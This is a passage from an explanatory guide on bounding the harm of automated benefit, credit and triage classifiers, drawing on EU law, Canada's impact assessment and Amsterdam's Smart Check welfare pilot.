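The best argument for the exemptions is that many harmless tools would otherwise be classified as high-risk. A program that translates benefit applications, schedules job interviews or emails applicants to confirm receipt works in a sensitive area but has almost no influence on who gets the benefit or the job. Regulating it as strictly as a program that ranks applicants would cost a lot and protect hardly anyone.

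The legislators also considered cost, and postponed the rules partly because the lack of standards and authorities threatened to make compliance much more expensive. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were largely cosmetic and mainly bought time.

Critics object more to letting companies decide whether the law applies to their own products than to exempting a translation program. In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, more than a hundred civil society organisations called the exemption a dangerous loophole for that reason. An open letter that Uuk describes makes a related complaint about the rules for the most advanced models. It says that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

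The assessment also depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes in its own instructions and advertising. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the provider's material promotes them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. This could affect companies that sell general decision models such as Jev. An operator that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

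These safeguards address much of the criticism on paper, but an authority can use them only after it notices a problem. The conditions look reasonable, but it is hard to check whether a system meets them. An assessor can partly check this by comparing the purpose in the provider's record with the list of actions each label actually triggers. If the record describes a filing tool and the list includes suspending a payment, the exemption probably doesn't apply.

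### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

An operator that only supplies a score may also have duties under EU data protection law. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

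Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, all of which require safeguards. The safeguards for contracts and consent include the right to ask for a human to intervene and to contest the decision.

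On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from a person with a low score.

The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the law had treated the lender as the only decision-maker, the agency could have refused to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The judge in the humanities grants case, applying very different law, also refused to let an institution disclaim responsibility for a label that determined what happened to people.

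The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so the assessor has to look at how recipients behave. If a lender refuses 97% of applicants with low scores, that alone proves little, since it might refuse nearly everyone. But if it refuses only 20% of otherwise similar applicants with high scores, low scores clearly account for most of the refusals in the first group. An agency that doesn't know these figures can't safely assume that its customers make up their own minds.

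In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract. The customer was entitled to a clear account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and a complicated formula was not enough. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

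The July 2026 law left Article 22 unchanged. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword the article, partly to clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The assessor should check the proposal's status before relying on the current wording.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government uses a method closer to the earlier steps of this assessment. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before launching a system that makes or helps to make administrative decisions. The questions cover, among other things, whether the effects of a decision can be reversed and how long they will last. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

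| Level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Suppose a Canadian department planned to copy HMRC's 2025 Child Benefit checks, which suspended payments before claimants could respond. An official might call the effects likely reversible, because eligible families would get their money back, and short-term, because most would wait weeks or a few months. These two answers point to Level II.

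The actual level depends on the total score, which also covers factors such as the data and the algorithm's design. Suppose the department scores 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. The questionnaire also gives points for precautions, such as consulting experts, testing the data for bias and offering a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Here the score would fall to 47.6%, which is Level II, and the system could suspend payments without a person making the final decision.

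This method has an advantage over the AI Act's exemption because a department can't avoid the questions about lasting harm by calling its system a sorting tool. But the department still answers the questions itself, and it can earn points for having a procedure without showing that the procedure works. HMRC badly underestimated the risk of its own scheme, and it might have done the same when answering these questions.

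Adding the answers together also lets good paperwork offset a severe harm, much as an average can hide a few evictions. The assessor should therefore answer the questions on reversibility and duration twice, once for a typical claimant and once for the one who would be hurt most. In the copied scheme, the harm to a family that missed its rent and lost its home would fit the description of Level III or IV, even if the department's total score put the system at Level II.

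## Adding limits and deciding whether to launch, pause or stop

If the calculated harm is too high or has no upper limit, the operator can change the design before giving up on the system. Most useful changes restrict what can happen after the classifier assigns a label, and don't alter the classifier itself.

### Limiting the number of people

The simplest restriction is a cap on how many flags the software can pass on each week. The earlier cap of 600 was above the benefits office's usual 556, so it guarded only against a fault. A cap of 50 also reduces the everyday harm. About 71% of the office's flags are wrong, so if the software selects 50 of the usual 556 at random, about 36 will be wrong.

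| | No cap | 50 flags a week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags per week | 396 | 36 |
| Wrong flags in ten weeks | 3,960 | 356 |
| Wrong flags in ten weeks if a fault flags every claim | 198,000 | 500 at most |
| Ineligible claims found in ten weeks | 1,600 | 144 |

The last row shows the cap's drawback. Suppose an ineligible claim costs £100 a week until the office finds it. After ten weeks the office will have paid about £730,000 on claims it would have stopped without the cap. By then the cap will also have spared about 3,600 eligible people a wrong flag, which avoids about £1.1 million of harm at £300 each. But the extra payments accelerate, because each week's undetected claims add to those from earlier weeks, while the harm avoided grows steadily. After about 15 weeks the extra payments exceed the harm avoided, so a cap this low suits a launch better than permanent use.

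That comparison counts a lost pound the same no matter who loses it. Taxpayers share the cost of undetected fraud, while a wrongly flagged family bears its loss alone, so the office could reasonably keep the cap for longer.

Choosing the 50 highest scores each week would probably find more ineligible claims than choosing at random, but it wouldn't show how accurate the other flags are. Ten weeks of random selection gives 500 cases, enough to estimate the share of wrong flags to within about four percentage points. The office can then raise the cap in stages, each time waiting for the previous stage's cases to close. HMRC failed to do this in 2025 and then started again at 50 enquiries a week. Claims above the cap must go through the ordinary process, because leaving them in a queue would only postpone the harm.

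In triage, a cap on flags would limit how many patients get prompt help. If a classifier calls doctors to 100 patients a week, 12 of them seriously ill, a cap of 50 alerts chosen at random would delay treatment for about six of those 12. The hospital should instead limit how many patients may skip an examination because of a reassuring label. This takes more staff time, and other patients may wait longer.

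### Limiting how badly each person is harmed

Giving people notice lets them correct a mistake before they lose anything. If the benefits office allows four weeks for a reply, it pays an extra £400 on each ineligible claim it flags, or about £58,000 for the 144 it finds in ten weeks. Notice protects only people who receive it, so the office should try more than one way of reaching them and, unlike Michigan's system, shouldn't treat silence as an admission.

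A partial suspension limits the loss for people who get the notice but can't prove their case in time. Withholding a quarter of a £100 weekly payment for up to four weeks costs a claimant at most £100, compared with £400 under a full suspension. For 500 people, the maximum loss falls from £200,000 to £50,000.

Some steps, such as deleting a banned user's files or selling a debtor's home, should be impossible to take based on a label alone. The operator can enforce this by denying the classifier's software permission to take those steps. A rule in the staff manual is weaker, because a busy employee can overlook it.

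Another option is to automate only favourable decisions. In one Amsterdam scheme for self-employed people, software grants about 5% of applications without an employee when the applicant's answers match other records, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. A wrong approval can still do harm if the government later demands the money back, as happened to Dutch parents. The operator can limit this harm by promising not to reclaim money it granted by mistake.

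### Limiting how long errors last

An expiry date ends a label's effects unless somebody confirms the label with new evidence. Every copy of the label must include the date. The operator must also block repeat flags, or the classifier could suspend the same person again the day after the first suspension ends. For shared labels, the operator can let recipients look up the current label without storing it. If recipients must store it, the contract should require them to delete withdrawn labels and confirm the deletion.

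An automatic stop needs a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone's mood or workload. The benefits office expects about 36 wrong flags in each weekly batch of 50, so it could program the system to pause whenever a fully closed batch contains 43 or more. Chance alone would trigger a pause about once in 85 weeks, but if precision fell from 29% to 15%, each batch would have about an even chance of triggering one. Since a batch may take two months to close, the cap has to limit the damage in the meantime.

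The system should also stop on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. An operator who forgets the audit then loses the classifier. Under an ordinary review schedule, the classifier would keep running and the claimants would bear the risk.

### When the classifier declines to decide

A classifier can also abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Another Amsterdam algorithm either deducts someone's wages from their benefit automatically or gives the case to an employee, according to the Algorithm Register.

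Abstaining works only if someone has time to review the cases. Suppose the benefits office's classifier abstains on 2% of its 20,000 weekly claims, and each of these 400 claims takes half an hour to check. Four reviewers with 30 hours a week each can handle 240. After ten weeks, 1,600 claims are waiting, and a new one will wait almost seven weeks. The office can keep paying people in the meantime, so the delay does them fairly little harm. An emergency department has no similarly safe default, so abstaining there may only delay a dangerous decision.

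### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair classifier for welfare applications and tested it on a limited scale before deciding whether to keep it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project with the city's cooperation. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and, in more technical detail, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

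When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may send the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

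The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 got the label "investigation-worthy".

One employee then checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff not to rely too heavily on the label. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

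The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, did not. It persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### The bias tests

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

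| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The third row, the product of the first two, was the city's measure of fairness, because the city wanted every group to bear an equal share of unnecessary investigations. By that measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, although a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to get a wrong flag as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

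To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among applications that hadn't. This almost removed the difference by nationality in the city's measure, but it widened the gap in the second row of the table and made the model less fair to full-time parents. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

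### The live pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

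The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose the scores were accurate for training data in which half the cases needed investigating, but only 7% of applicants did. The odds implied by a score of 0.56 would then have to be multiplied by 7/93, so an applicant with that score would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

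The pilot may also have been too small to measure bias reliably. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, that probability would be about 3%.

Pulitzer Center describes a plan for a person to review the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had run the corrected model on new applications without acting on its labels, it could still have made this comparison, and it would probably have noticed the excess flags before anybody was investigated.

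Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project instead. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam's trial can be read favourably. The city decided in advance to judge the model on bias and effectiveness, tried it on a limited number of people, measured the results and stopped within months. Michigan's system, by contrast, ran for 22 months with a far worse error rate. Amsterdam spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is little compared with the cost of the Dutch or Australian scandals.

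Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it had used every recommended safeguard on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use past data to judge what its citizens will do. He also pointed out that removing one bias could leave others that are harder to find, such as bias against migrant women in certain postcodes. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and thought the council should have debated it. She also asked whether the city could have spent the money on staff to contact residents in person. Amnesty International now wants a ban on risk profiling by governments, and wants public bodies to stop using it immediately. The journalist Marjolein van Trigt (2026), who reported this in the Dutch publication *Binnenlands Bestuur*, writes that strikingly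 little evidence shows such profiling works.

Critics of the decision to stop reply that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that many of de Zwart's arguments also applied to the caseworkers. This is a good reason to fix the manual process. In 2024 the city said in *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* that a second employee checks every decision on an application and that it would try adding random checks to see whether bias affects its enforcement.

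The favourable reading is right that the pilot kept a disappointing model from doing much damage, but a careful pilot doesn't make the project worth starting. The city could have considered the Participation Council's objection about the 3% without a pilot, and no test result could have answered de Zwart's question about legitimacy. Elected councillors should have settled that question before the city spent years on the model. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, likewise advise organisations to ask whether to use AI for a task at all before asking how.

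### Writing the bound down

A consequence bound should fit on a page so that the people who run the system will read it. After HMRC's first rollout, the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* called on HMRC to be clear about how much risk it will accept. "We will minimise wrongful suspensions" doesn't make that clear, because no result could breach it.

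For the benefits office, a completed bound might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Limit | At most 50 people flagged a week and 500 before the next audit. Four weeks' notice, then at most £25 a week withheld for four weeks. No more than £100 per person or £50,000 in total. Nobody outside the office receives the label. |
| Mechanism | The payment software rejects the 51st flag in a week and any second flag on the same person before the audit. It restores full payment after four weeks. It accepts no flags after week ten unless an auditor renews the system. |
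| Evidence | In a test, staff submitted 1,000 false flags in one night and the software accepted 50. All 20 test suspensions ended on time. A search found no copies of the labels elsewhere. |
| Person who can stop it | The head of payments, or a named deputy, without anyone's permission. Neither has a savings target. |
| Changes that void it | A new model, threshold, data source or search period; a different form or order of checks; a new recipient; a higher cap. |
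| Accepted price | About 1,450 more ineligible claims left unfound in ten weeks than without the cap. |

The evidence entry covers the mechanism that enforces the limit, because the limit has to hold even when the classifier is wrong every time. The classifier's error rate and the results of testing human review belong in the estimate of ordinary harm. The list of voiding changes would have included HMRC's decisions to move the payroll check and lengthen the form.

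Someone outside the project should check the document, because this assessment leaves a lot of room for discretion. Caetano and colleagues warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk whenever they have such discretion.

### Launching, pausing and stopping

The operator can launch when software or another enforced control limits every action on the list, a trial run without consequences has given acceptable results, and a named person has accepted in writing the harm the system may still cause. It shouldn't launch if a label alone can trigger an irreversible action, if an unknown recipient can act on the label, or if a simpler method, such as random checks or a clearer application form, would do about as well.

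In triage, the person who accepts the trade-off should also say which patients will wait longer and when someone will next check on them. Bounding the harm requires a maximum time between checks, since the operator can't limit how severe an undetected illness becomes.

The operator should pause the system as soon as any of these happens:

- The system exceeds a limit, or a test shows that it could.
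- Somebody makes one of the changes that void the bound.
- A closed batch contains more wrong flags than the trigger allows.
- Replies or appeals arrive faster than staff can handle them.
- The person who can stop the system leaves and nobody has replaced them.

Pausing must do more than stop new labels. The benefits office would also restore payments it had suspended, except in cases someone had already confirmed from independent evidence. A hospital needs a substitute ready, such as nurses who assess every patient, and should practise switching to it, because pausing without a substitute could delay care more than the fault did. One person should be able to pause the system on suspicion, but restarting it should require a written explanation of what went wrong and a new test.

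The operator should stop permanently if the fault returns after a repair, if the system causes a harm that the bound was supposed to prevent, or if it does no better than the process it replaced. The operator should set a deadline for repairs before launch, when nobody has a failing project to defend. Smart Check failed both of the city's own criteria. De Koning's extra year might have fixed the threshold and shown whether the bias was real. But the city had no agreed deadline to hold him to, and ending the project was reasonable given the results it had.

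Switching the classifier off doesn't withdraw the labels it has produced. The operator still has to recall copies of those labels, reopen the cases that relied on them and repay what it wrongly took, so the launch budget should include the cost of shutting the system down.
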